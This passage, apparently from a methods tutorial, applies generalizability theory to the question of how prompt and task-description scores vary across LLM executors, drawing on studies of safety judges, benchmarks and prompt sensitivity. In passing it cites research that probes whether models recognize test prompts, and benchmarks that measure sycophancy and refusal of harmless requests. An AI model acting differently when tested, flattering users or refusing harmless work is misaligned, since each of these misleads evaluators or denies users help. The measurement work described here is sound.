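Adding items reduces only the terms that contain n_I. In Brennan's invented writing test, three essay topics and two raters give a generalizability coefficient of 0.74. The classical formula for doubling a test's length predicts 0.85 with six topics, but the true figure is 0.82 because adding topics does not reduce the interaction between writers and raters.

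We can illustrate a fixed budget of 300 answers per description with the invented table of three descriptions and three executors that we used to separate noise from interaction. In squared percentage points, σ²_D was 58 after subtracting the noise, and σ²_DE was 4. For a single answer, σ²_DI was 200, σ²_DEI was 300 and the component for runs was 500.

| Executors | Items | Runs | Relative error variance | Eρ² |
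|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 10.7 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 7.3 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 50 | 2 | 9.0 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 30 | 1 | 9.7 | 0.86 |

As before, new items are a better use of the budget than repeated runs. Ten executors are worse than three because each gets only 30 items, which raises σ²_DI/n_I from 2 to 6.7.

With one run, the last two terms of the formula depend only on the total number of answers, B = n_E · n_I. We therefore only have to balance σ²_DE/n_E against σ²_DI/n_I, and the sum is smallest when

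n_E = √( B · σ²_DE / σ²_DI )

The formula gives 2.4 executors for the invented components, so two or three are best. If σ²_DE were 40 instead of 4, about eight executors with 38 items each would be best. The formula assumes every answer costs the same. If some executors cost more, one can instead compare designs by price, as the Stanford AIMS Lab does for cheap test items and expensive human raters.

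*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies a D study to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Judge models decided whether 141 responses from four chat models were safe. Messing started from a design with one judge, one wording of the judge's instructions and no repeats, then calculated the standard error of the average safety score for 360 other designs.

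| Design | Cost | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Some responses traded for more judges | 1× | 9% |
| 3 prompts, 3 judges, 1 run | 9× | 49% |
| 5 prompts, 3 judges, 8 runs | 120× | a further 5% |

The standard error fell by 49%. Dividing the whole error variance by nine would have cut the standard error by 67%, and dividing it by three would have cut it by 42%. The actual reduction is closer to 42% because most of the variance involved the judges, and there were only three of them. The design that costs 120 times as much still has three judges, so it gains little.

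The best way to divide a budget can depend on the test. Messing also studied MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that needs no judge because it has an answer key. Most of the variance came from the questions, so the D study allocated the budget to new questions until a pool of 200 ran out, and only then to other wordings of the prompt. Asking each question three times instead made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same budget.

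The best design depends on the components, so Messing recommends estimating them in a small pilot study before spending most of the budget. For task descriptions, the pilot should include several executors.

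## Which descriptions and executors should the result hold for?

How many executors to test depends on which executors the score should hold for. The same table of scores can be good evidence for a company that runs only the tested models but poor evidence for a researcher whose claim covers untested ones.

### Fixed and random facets

A facet is random if the conditions in the study represent a larger set, and fixed if they are the whole set of interest. A result is a claim about other executors of the same kind if executors are random, but only about the ones in the table if executors are fixed.

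If we treat the n executors in the table as fixed, a description's universe score is its average over those n executors, so its interactions with them are part of what we want to measure. The variance of the universe scores rises from σ²_D to σ²_D + σ²_DE/n, and the error no longer includes the terms for the executors and their interaction with the descriptions.

Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025) show the effect in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, using 419 pupils' texts that two raters marked on eight scales, including vocabulary and spelling. The dependability coefficient is 0.89 if the scales stand for a larger set of possible scales, and 0.95 if only these eight matter. The second figure comes from the same marks but supports a narrower claim, and the researchers warn against fixing a facet just to get a higher coefficient.

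In a middle case, a product supports N models and a study tests n of them, chosen at random. The error variance from the interaction is then σ²_DE · (1/n − 1/N), which is zero when the study tests all N. The next table applies this formula to Singh and colleagues' four prompts and four models, again using the residual in place of σ²_DE.

| The result should hold for | Variance of universe scores | Relative error variance | Eρ² |
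|---|---|---|---|
| Only the four models tested | 304 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ten models, including these four | 279 | 25 | 0.92 |
| An unlimited set of similar models | 263 | 41 | 0.87 |

The two variances add up to 304 in every row, the variance of the four prompts' averages. The 1.00 is too high in practice because some of the residual is noise, which counts as error whichever executors the result should hold for.

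### Are executors fixed or random?

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats models as fixed and prompt wordings as random. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose judge models on purpose and generally don't want to generalize to a population of models.

The first reason is weak because researchers also write their prompts on purpose, and testing companies select and train their human raters. Brennan concedes that hardly any facet is a literal random draw. The second reason is good when it is true, but it is often false for executors, because someone who publishes a method for writing instructions hopes that other people will use it with other models.

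Messing doesn't treat the judges as strictly fixed either, because the paper's confidence intervals include variance for new judges. This makes the 95% intervals too wide when the target is the average over the judges actually used, and they contain it 99 to 100% of the time. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. Adding comparisons only narrowed the interval around one combination's average.

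In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that combine several model calls into one answer. The study measures models, so they correspond to our descriptions, and its scaffolds and benchmarks correspond to our executors. Gringras treats all three as random, and treats scaffolds and benchmarks this way to find out whether a model's position would stay the same with another scaffold or benchmark. This reason applies well to our executors, since we want to know whether a description's position would stay the same with another executor.

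In the same paper, a scaffold that splits each question into parts lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Gringras got this interval by resampling the questions while keeping the same six models, so it applies only to those models. On the benchmark for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), the scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An interval for the effect on models in general would have to allow for such differences between models.

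Lin's study of depression ratings is closer to our case because the models were the raters. It treats the models as random, counting the differences between them as error and dividing those differences by the number of models.

Researchers sometimes treat effects as random for purely statistical reasons. *DEPART* (2026) compares seven models on about 18 benchmarks and in 54 languages, which gives hundreds of interactions. Estimating each one separately would overfit the data, so the study treats them as random, which pulls poorly measured estimates towards zero. Researchers who use random effects are therefore not necessarily making a claim about models they didn't test.

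For most published comparisons of descriptions, random executors seem the better choice, while a company that has settled on its models should treat them as fixed. Researchers can decide after collecting the data. Huebner and colleagues estimate the components with every facet random and distinguish fixed from random facets only when they calculate the coefficients, so reporting both versions takes little extra work. One limit of treating executors as random is that this year's models can't be a random sample of next year's, which will probably be stronger.

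### Whose reading matters?

If a description is an instruction for one particular model, only how that model interprets it matters. A good score that comes from the pairing is then as valuable as one that comes from the description's general quality, so the relevant quantity is D_d + (DE)_de for that executor.

This answer is harder to defend when the description is supposed to explain what the model has learned. The model might produce the right outputs because it already behaves that way, even if the description leaves out half of the rule. It might also respond to wording that no other reader would understand, such as the strings that AutoPrompt built with GPT-J's gradients. So an unusually good score with the described model is a reason for suspicion.

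A panel of independent models gives some protection, because the interaction becomes an error that averaging over the panel reduces. The average keeps what the text conveys to all the models. However, models that learned from similar data may misread a description in the same way, and that shared error counts towards σ²_D.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with those of trained human raters. Using only the cases where three models all agreed did not improve the match between the ratings and how much the pupils learned, and often made it worse. This is only indirect evidence about descriptions, because rating a lesson differs from following an instruction. The human raters watched videos while the models had only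 transcripts, which may explain part of the disagreement between models and humans.

If the description is for people, how they read it matters most. The statistical model of the scores then needs another term, (DK)_dk, for how well description d suits readers of kind k, where the kinds are models and people. All the models in a panel share this term, so a score matrix without people gives an estimate of σ²_D + σ²_DK instead of σ²_D.

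Suppose that σ²_D is 100, σ²_DK is 60 and σ²_DE among the models is 40. With four models, the generalizability coefficient appears to be 160/170, or 0.94. But if what suits models is independent of what suits people, the descriptions' average scores across the four models correlate at only 0.61 with their average scores across all human readers. Adding more models could not raise that correlation above 0.625. To find out how large σ²_DK is, a researcher has to test at least some of the descriptions on people.

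### The population of descriptions

σ²_D depends on which texts count as possible descriptions. The narrowest choice includes only paraphrases of one correct instruction, and σ²_D then measures sensitivity to wording.

Messing used four wordings of the prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the prompt terms contributed 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which made many answers so long that they were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because all versions had to keep the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

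That was reasonable for a study of paraphrases. A study of how well someone writes prompts should include the faulty one, because leaving out such a line is a typical mistake. The population is then every text the writer would produce for the task, weighted by how often the writer produces it. For antonyms, 60% of InstructGPT's instructions were "Reverse the input". If a researcher removes duplicates before building the matrix, this instruction counts no more than one that appeared once, and σ²_D no longer reflects the variation in what the writer produces.

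The widest population also contains wrong or empty descriptions. Suppose that a fraction q of the descriptions score Δ points lower than the others on average, and that the variance within each group is σ²_within. Then

σ²_D = σ²_within + q(1 − q) · Δ²

For example, suppose paraphrases of a correct instruction have a variance of 4 and the interaction has a variance of 16. With one executor, the generalizability coefficient is 4/20, or 0.2. If one description in ten is instead empty and scores 50 points lower, σ²_D rises to 4 + 0.09 × 2,500 = 229. With the same interaction variance, the coefficient rises to 229/245, or 0.93. The executor's scores still rank the paraphrases as badly as before, and the coefficient is high only because the executor reliably does better with an instruction than without one.

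The "no prompt" row had a similar effect in Singh and colleagues' table. Empty and wrong descriptions are useful for checking that the test works, but it is better to report σ²_D without them if the choice is between plausible descriptions.

### Intervals from a few executors

Estimates of σ²_E are very uncertain with few executors. The next table gives 95% limits for the true variance as multiples of the estimate, assuming normally distributed effects and almost no noise or interaction.

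| Executors | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |

If the estimate from five executors is 200, the true variance could be anywhere from about 70 to 1,650. With 20 descriptions and five executors, the interaction has 76 degrees of freedom, so the limits for σ²_DE are narrower, at about 0.75 and 1.4 times the estimate. But these limits assume that the interactions are independent. If the interactions come mostly from differences in the executors' slopes, as in the iPrompt table, five executors supply only five slopes, however many descriptions there are.

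A coefficient combines several components, and researchers often use a bootstrap to get an interval for it. In a score matrix with random executors, this works as follows:

1. Draw as many executors as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the components and the coefficient from the columns of those executors.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

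Gringras resampled the models 10,000 times in this way. Only five of the six models had valid scores on every benchmark. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The average safety score could therefore be anywhere from useless to quite reliable for ranking models, and Gringras argues against using it to decide whether to release a model. The lower limit is exactly zero probably because the analysis replaced negative variance estimates with zero.

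Even this wide interval is only approximate. Five models allow just 126 different resamples, and a typical one contains only three or four of the models. The repeated models also reduce the variance between models by a fifth on average. (Multiplying that variance by 5/4 corrects for this.)

The bootstrap should resample whatever the result is meant to generalize over. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, resamples combinations of model and prompt. This suits its estimate of the variance between combinations. The same resampling would usually give too narrow an interval for a claim about new models, because all combinations with the same model share that model's effect.

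A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each component, which describes how large the component is likely to be, and updates it with the scores. The resulting interval never includes negative variances. Hardy and Kim used this approach to split up the squared differences between the models' ratings and the pupils' progress. The choice of model accounted for 7% of the variance (95% interval 2 to 18%), and the choice of prompt accounted for 2% (0 to 58%).

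The study had 16 models but only three families of prompts, which is probably the main reason the second interval is so wide. Hardy and Kim call the choice of prompt a weak lever, but an interval that reaches 58% can't establish that. With only three families, the result also depends strongly on the prior, so the analysis is worth repeating with a different one.

A simpler check is to leave out one executor at a time. In Messing's safety data, the terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance with all three judges and 68 to 83% when any one was dropped, so no single judge was responsible for the result.

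The iPrompt table's shares are much less stable under this check. Dropping OPT raised the descriptions' share from 42% to 83%, and a new calculation gives 31% without GPT-J, 24% without GPT-NeoX and 32% without GPT-3. The executors' share ranges from 4% to 56%. Even a stable result would not replace an interval, because all the executors in a study may differ from those outside it.

Missing cells add to the uncertainty. Gringras had to discard Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy scores because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered in its place. Leaving Gemini 3 Pro out gave the coefficient of 0.251. Restricted maximum likelihood, which could use the valid scores of all six models, gave 0.37, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.89.

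That method is safe if the reason a score is missing is unrelated to what the score would have been, which is plausible for a mix-up between models. It is less safe if the score is missing because the executor gave no answer or exceeded the length limit with that description. Counting those cases as wrong and reporting the results under both methods is usually better.

### Related executors

The intervals above treat every executor as an independent draw, but related executors provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

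*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Some researchers try to measure whether a language model recognizes a test by recording its internal activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use, then taking the difference between the two averages. The score is how well this difference separates new cases. Noël wrote six texts of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, called wrappers. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wrapper.

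The models are the objects of measurement here, and the wrappers are the facet. Treating the wrappers as 36 exchangeable draws gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.629. Analysing them as a 6 × 6 crossing gives 0.257. Wrappers with the same test announcement share its interaction with each model, and there are only six announcements to average over. The simpler analysis mistakes part of this interaction for a real difference between models. With n_a texts of one kind and n_b of the other, that part is

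(1 − df_a/df_t) · σ²_ma/n_a + (1 − df_b/df_t) · σ²_mb/n_b

where σ²_ma and σ²_mb are the models' interactions with the two kinds of text, df_a is n_a − 1, df_b is n_b − 1, and df_t is n_a · n_b − 1. In a 6 × 6 design, it comes to one-seventh of σ²_ma + σ²_mb.

The same error is easy to make with executors. Four models with five system prompts each make 20 executors, but averaging over them divides a description's interaction with the models by only four.

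Noël acknowledges that the 36 wrappers were designed, not sampled from what researchers write, so the size of the wrapper effect applies only to that design. The wrappers don't seem unusually extreme, though. Two earlier studies reported correlations with opposite signs, and both fall within the range the 36 wrappers produced.

Model families are probably the most common way in which executors are related. Models in one family often have similar training data and methods, so they may share quirks. A nested analysis places each executor within a family and gives both levels their own interaction with the descriptions. With n_F equally large families and n_E executors in total, the relative error variance is

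σ²_DF/n_F + σ²_DE(F)/n_E

where σ²_DF is the interaction with families and σ²_DE(F) is the interaction with executors within a family. If both are 8, eight executors from one family have an error variance of 9. Eight from two families have 5, and eight from eight families have 2.

Noël fitted a nested statistical model to seven language models from three families. The interaction between family and wrapper accounted for 9.3% of the variance, and the coefficient for comparing families with a single wrapper was 0.00002. Adding three models from a fourth family, SmolLM2, raised the coefficient to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because the three SmolLM2 models all have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so a difference in size looks like a difference between families.

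Three or four families are too few to estimate σ²_DF well, but using more families reduces its effect even when its size is unknown. With a budget for eight executors, it is therefore better to include several families than many sizes from one family.

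## How large are the effects when the same instructions go to many models?

No published study seems to have taken task descriptions that models worked out from examples, given them to several other models to execute, and split the variance in the scores. Singh and colleagues' table of four prompts and four models comes close, but it is too small to support firm conclusions. Several larger studies gave the same instructions to many models, but whoever wrote those instructions already knew the task, so nearly all of them are correct. Descriptions worked out from examples are often wrong, like "add an 's'" for plurals, so they probably differ more in quality.

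### Do paraphrases keep the models in the same order?

The largest early study, *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), covered 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, the researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the official instructions and removed the paraphrases that misstated the task (10% on one benchmark and 16% on the other). For the other 14, they used paraphrases written by people. In their main experiment, they tested each instruction on 100 examples with 16 open models of at most 15 billion parameters.

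They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every instruction ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Tasks | Instructions per task | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY: 10 simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter | about 240 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard: 15 reasoning tasks | about 175 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite: 14 mixed tasks | 7 to 12 | 0.32 to 0.91 |

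With hundreds of instructions, W nearly equals the average rank correlation between the model rankings that two instructions produce. The rankings from two correct paraphrases of an LMENTRY instruction therefore had an average correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.5. Agreement was higher on BIG-bench Hard, perhaps because the comparison there excluded the five smallest models and every instruction included an example of the answer format.

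In 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, switching between the instructions in at least one pair reversed the order of most pairs of models. But 240 instructions make almost 29,000 pairs, so the most extreme pair will show many reversals partly by chance.

Kendall's W measures whether the ranking of models holds when the instruction changes, but we want to know whether the ranking of instructions holds when the model changes. Mizrahi and colleagues come closest to testing this with a Friedman test, which checks whether some instructions score consistently higher than others across the models. The result was significant for 21 of the 25 tasks, so the description affects scores even when all the instructions are correct paraphrases, but the test doesn't measure by how much.

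Pairing effects can be much larger than description effects. One of their examples makes a complete 2 × 2 table, with accuracies in per cent for two models from the same family:

| | Flan-T5 Large | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a word that excludes the letter…" | 54 | 19 |
| "Write a word that lacks the letter…" | 12 | 81 |

The description effects are 5 points, the executor effects 8.5 points and the interactions 26 points. The researchers picked this pair because it was striking. The accuracies reported for this task are all multiples of 1/26, so the test probably had only 26 items, one for each letter of the alphabet, which makes every cell quite noisy. But the swing is too large for noise to explain, and it wasn't limited to one pair of sentences. Across all the instructions in which "lacks" replaced "excludes", the smaller model lost 28 points on average and the larger one gained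 46.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 or earlier and many of them failed for reasons that had little to do with understanding the task. For example, one OpenAI model from that period went from a score of 8% to 85% on a rhyming question when a colon replaced a comma.

### Prompt and model shares in a creative task

The most complete split so far comes from Haase and colleagues, who in December 2025 had twelve models list uses for a plastic bottle. They set this task with ten prompts, a baseline and nine variants. Five variants each add one thing to the baseline: an example, hints about fields to draw on, a list of things to avoid, a request to think step by step, or the claim that the model is the most creative person on the planet. The other four keep the baseline's content but change its wording, format or sentence order, or add spelling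 mistakes.

| | Prompt | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of the ideas | 36.4% | 40.9% | 12.1% |
| Number of ideas (fluency) | 4.2% | 51.3% | 10.8% |

The rest is variation between runs of the same pair. For originality, prompts matter almost as much as models. The dependence ratio, the interaction's share of the combined interaction and prompt components, is only 0.25. By the formula for the number of executors, two models would be enough to rank these prompts with a coefficient of 0.8.

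The 95% interval for the 36.4% figure runs from 35.8 to 37.1%. It comes from resampling runs within each pair while keeping the same prompts and models, so it doesn't reflect how much the figure might change with ten other prompts.

Some of the pairings have a plausible explanation. The creative persona raised Grok 4.1's originality from 3.52 to 4.39 on the five-point scale, but Llama 3.3's only from 3.39 to 3.51. Haase and colleagues suggest that the persona helps only models that can play a role. A prompt that banned titles and colons lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 4.03 to 3.82, probably because Gemini normally uses a lot of colons, but raised GPT-5.2's from 3.50 to 3.65. With 100 runs per cell, this reversal is far too large to be noise.

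### When the wording matters mainly through the model

Averaging over several executors can hide a strong effect of wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, three judge models decided whether chatbot responses were safe. The judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for under 0.5%, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. A new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

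These percentages are shares of the variance of an average over many responses, wordings and judges, so we can't compare them directly with Haase and colleagues' shares, which are for single scores. Messing divides each variance component by the number of conditions averaged over, as in any D study, and this shrinks the variance between test items far more than the variance from wording.

On MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, the design had 200 questions, four wordings and three models. Questions account for about 80% of the variance of the average score, the interaction of question and model for 10.5%, models for 6.7%, and all the prompt terms together for 2.7%. If the whole 2.7% were a main effect of wording, which Messing divides by 4, wording would explain less than 0.1% of the variance of a single answer. If it were all an interaction between wording and question, which he divides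 by 800, the figure could be as high as about 9%. The published total doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

The comparison between the wording effect and its interaction with the judge is more reliable, because Messing divides both by the same number of wordings. He also divides the interaction by the three judges. Undoing that second division gives a dependence ratio of about 0.99, compared with 0.25 for originality. This figure is rough because it comes from three judges and a few wordings, and it depends on a small number of borderline cases, since 94% of the responses were clearly safe. Still, the 0.5% doesn't show that wording is unimportant for someone who uses a single judge.

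A larger set of prompts gave a similar result. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 prompts on six models. The models rated the quality of 2,780 health and life science articles from one to four stars, based on their titles and abstracts. The prompts use different verbs (score, rate, grade or assess), and some allow fractional scores or mention that the rating is based only on the title and abstract. A prompt's strength is the rank correlation between the model's ratings and those of one human expert.

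If good prompts were good for every model, the strengths of the 58 prompts would correlate strongly between models. They mostly don't:

| | Magistral | Qwen3 | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.20 | −0.68 |
| Magistral | | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3 | | | 0.34 | 0.52 | −0.23 |
| Llama 4 Scout | | | | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | | | | | 0.38 |

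Gemma 3 and ChatGPT (here a small model identified in the paper as both 4.1-mini and 4o-mini) respond to instructions in nearly opposite ways. Mentioning the title and abstract made Gemma's ratings worse, but ChatGPT's best prompt mentions them. Allowing fractions helped Gemma and hurt ChatGPT.

The study doesn't estimate variance components, but its table allows a rough calculation. The fifteen correlations average 0.14. If the spread of scores across prompts were the same for every model, this average would be the generalizability coefficient for one executor. The dependence ratio would then be 0.86, and ranking the prompts with a coefficient of 0.8 would take about 25 models.

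That is probably too pessimistic, because noise also lowers the correlations, and every model except Gemma rated each article only once per prompt. For DeepSeek R1, the strengths of the 58 prompts range only from 0.185 to 0.257, so there were only small differences to rank. For Llama 4 Scout they range from 0.027 to 0.403, so a poor choice of prompt would have made its ratings almost worthless. The 58 prompts also fall into only about 16 groups, and the prompts within each group differ mainly in their verbs.

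Someone who can't tell which prompt suits a model can average the ratings from many prompts. For all five models other than Gemma, the average over all 58 prompts matched the expert better than the best single prompt did. DeepSeek's correlation, for example, rose from 0.257 with its best prompt to 0.417 with the average. Much of this gain may come from the number of ratings rather than the different wordings, because averaging many ratings turns whole stars into a finer scale. Gemma's results give a fairer comparison because they used ten ratings either way, all from one prompt or spread over equivalent prompts. Spreading them raised the correlation in 15 of the 16 groups, but only by 0.01 to 0.05.

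### When other settings vary along with the wording

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) varied the prompt template, the number of worked examples and the randomness of the output, and called the combination the implementation. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under all 36 combinations on each of four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
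| TruthfulQA (repeating common falsehoods) | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| XSTest (refusing harmless requests) | 9.3% | 22.2% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 9.1% | 34.7% |
| ToxiGen (recognizing hate speech) | 1.8% | 26.6% |

Interactions account for another 41 to 54%, more than either main effect on any of the benchmarks. Some of these interactions, such as template with number of examples, don't involve the model, so they aren't evidence of pairing effects. The shares are also measured as η², which counts noise as an effect. In a grid of this size, pure noise would give an average of 2% for the model, 7% for the implementation and 24% for the interactions. The model's 1.8% on ToxiGen is therefore no more than noise would produce. Li and colleagues recommend reading the split only as a rough indication of which factor matters more.

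The researchers' count of how often the models change places is more reliable, because it requires no variance estimates. For this count, they used 48 combinations of settings, which included two ways of scoring the answers. On XSTest, they could produce all six possible orders of the three models by choosing among these combinations. On TruthfulQA, the closest pair of models was split almost evenly, with one model ahead in 48% of the combinations. When the researchers allowed only one way of scoring, the model that was less often ahead in the closest pair on TruthfulQA led in 36% of the combinations.

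Software errors can look like pairing effects. An earlier version of the study's code cut off the end of long prompts, sometimes including the question. Fixing this and seven other bugs changed Yi-1.5's scores by up to 51 points, Qwen's by up to 16 and Mistral's by up to 21. Anyone analysing the old scores might have concluded that Yi was unusually sensitive to long prompts.

For agents, the wording is only a small part of the instructions a model receives. A harness supplies the system prompt and the tools, and controls the order of the model's steps. Messing reanalysed 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and estimated that a typical pairing of model and harness adds or subtracts 3.5 points. Two models that are equally good on average would therefore typically differ by about 5 points under any one harness. The benchmark's own intervals did not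 overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once Messing included the variance from harnesses, they overlapped for all 16.

### Why the shares differ so much

The next table compares the studies. A dash means the published results don't allow an estimate. The dependence ratios are new calculations.

| Study and outcome | Design | Prompt | Model | Interaction | Noise separated? | Dependence ratio |
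|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 10 prompts, 12 models | 36% | 41% | 12% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | 10 prompts, 12 models | 4% | 51% | 11% | Yes | 0.72 |
| Messing, safety (variance of a mean) | 5 wordings, 3 judges | under 0.5% | 44% | 12% | Yes | about 0.99 |
| Messing, MMLU (variance of a mean) | 4 wordings, 3 models | 2.7%, all prompt terms | 7% | – | Yes | – |
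| Li and colleagues, four benchmarks | 36 settings, 3 models | 19–35%, all settings | 2–25% | 41–54%, all interactions | No | – |
| *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* | 58 prompts, 6 models | – | – | – | No | about 0.86 |
| Mizrahi and colleagues, accuracy | 7 to 240 instructions per task, up to 16 models | – | – | – | No | – |
| Singh and colleagues, mathematics | 4 prompts, 4 models | 42% | 33% | 26% | No | 0.38 |

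The prompt's share ranges from almost nothing to 42%, and much of that range comes from how much the prompts differ. We used Haase and colleagues' averages for every pair to repeat their split with only the baseline and its four minor variations. The prompts' share of the variance in originality then falls from 36% to 10%, while the models' share rises from 41% to 67% and the interaction's share drops to 6%. In absolute terms, the prompt component shrinks to about a seventh of its original size and the model component hardly changes. The dependence ratio rises to 0.37, so a ranking of near-paraphrases depends more on the model than a ranking of distinct strategies does.

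Messing's wordings are closer to these minor variations. He excluded one faulty wording that would have raised the prompts' share on MMLU from 2.7% to 70%, and induced descriptions are often faulty too.

The choice of models matters in the same way. Haase and colleagues tested twelve models, ranging from one with 12 billion parameters to the best commercial models of the time, and differences between models account for a large share of the variance on both of their measures. Li and colleagues tested three models of about the same size that all score fairly well on ToxiGen, so even modest effects of the settings are larger than the differences between the models on that benchmark.

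Stronger models may also be less sensitive to the choice of template and scoring method, but only on some tasks. Li and colleagues reran four combinations of the two with larger versions of two of their models. With the larger Qwen model, the gap between the best and worst scores fell from 22 points to 4 on ToxiGen and from 35 to 7 on XSTest, but grew from 49 to 63 on TruthfulQA. The larger Yi model showed the same pattern.

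How much an instruction can affect a model's response depends on the task. A multiple-choice question already contains most of the information the model needs, so the instruction adds little beyond the answer format. A request for creative ideas leaves nearly everything open, so specifying the kind of ideas wanted can change the whole response. Instruction induction is probably somewhere in between. Its answers are usually right or wrong, but the executor has to identify the task from the description and whatever it can infer from the input.

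The choice of scale can matter a lot, as the number of ideas shows. All twelve models wrote fewer ideas with the creative persona than with the baseline prompt, so the direction of the prompt's effect was consistent. But GPT-5.1 went from 216 ideas to 55, while Mistral Nemo went from 11 to 9. In plain counts, the two GPT-5 models dominate the result, and most of the prompt's effect appears as an interaction between prompt and model.

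We can take the logarithm of each average count, so that halving the number of ideas counts the same for every model, and repeat the split. Leaving out the variation between runs, the shares become:

| | Prompt | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counts | 6% | 77% | 16% |
| Logarithms | 11% | 81% | 8% |

When logarithms replace plain counts, the dependence ratio falls from 0.72 to about 0.4, and the number of models needed to rank the prompts falls from eleven to three. Both measures are valid. Someone who pays for every idea might care about plain counts, but the logarithms better describe how the models respond to the prompt. Similarly, the prompt terms on MMLU rise from 2.7% to 6.1% when Messing uses log-odds instead of accuracy, perhaps because the accuracies were around 85%, where the same difference in accuracy produces a larger difference in log-odds than it would near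 50%.

Finally, only some of the studies separate the interaction from noise. Messing repeated the runs, as did Haase and colleagues, so noise hardly affects their interaction estimates. Some of the interaction that Li and colleagues report, and some of the disagreement between instructions in Mizrahi and colleagues' rankings, must be noise, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much.

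Repeated runs wouldn't solve the problem for every design. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in correctness to altered questions, but they gave each question its own set of typos and paraphrases. No single alteration applies to all the questions, so their data can't show whether one way of writing a prompt is generally better than another. Testing that requires running every description on the same items with the same executors.

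## Do descriptions work better with the model they were written or tuned for?

A description's origin may predict part of its interaction with the executor. If a model wrote a description, or someone chose it because it scored well with that model, the pair may score higher than the description's general quality and the executor's general strength would suggest. Honovich and colleagues worried about this when InstructGPT executed its own instructions. We call the extra points the own-model advantage, δ. To measure it, we need several models that write descriptions and also execute each other's.

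### The writer-by-executor matrix

Suppose n models each write descriptions for a task, and the same n models execute all of them. The scores form an n × n matrix with writers as rows and executors as columns, and each model's score with its own descriptions lies on the diagonal. For writer i and executor j, the score is

y_ij = μ + W_i + E_j + δ · [i = j] + r_ij

where W_i is the writer effect, E_j is the executor effect, [i = j] is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and r_ij is the rest of the interaction plus noise. We can estimate δ in three steps:

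1. Double-centre the matrix, which means calculating each cell's interaction residual as in the earlier tables.
2. Average the n residuals on the diagonal.
3. Multiply that average by n/(n − 1).

The multiplication is necessary because an own-model advantage of δ also raises the averages that we subtract. Each diagonal cell adds δ/n to its row mean and its column mean, and together the diagonal cells add δ/n to the grand mean. A diagonal residual therefore contains only δ − δ/n − δ/n + δ/n = δ(n − 1)/n of the advantage, and every other residual contains −δ/n. The squares of these terms add up to (n − 1)δ², which is the part of the interaction sum of squares that the own-model advantage accounts for.

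Because every writer and every executor appears exactly once on the diagonal, the estimate of δ equals the mean of the diagonal cells minus the mean of all the other cells.

The scores in this matrix are invented.

| | Executor A | Executor B | Executor C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 80 | 67 | 51 | 66 |
| Writer B | 65 | 64 | 51 | 60 |
| Writer C | 65 | 49 | 48 | 54 |
| Mean | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

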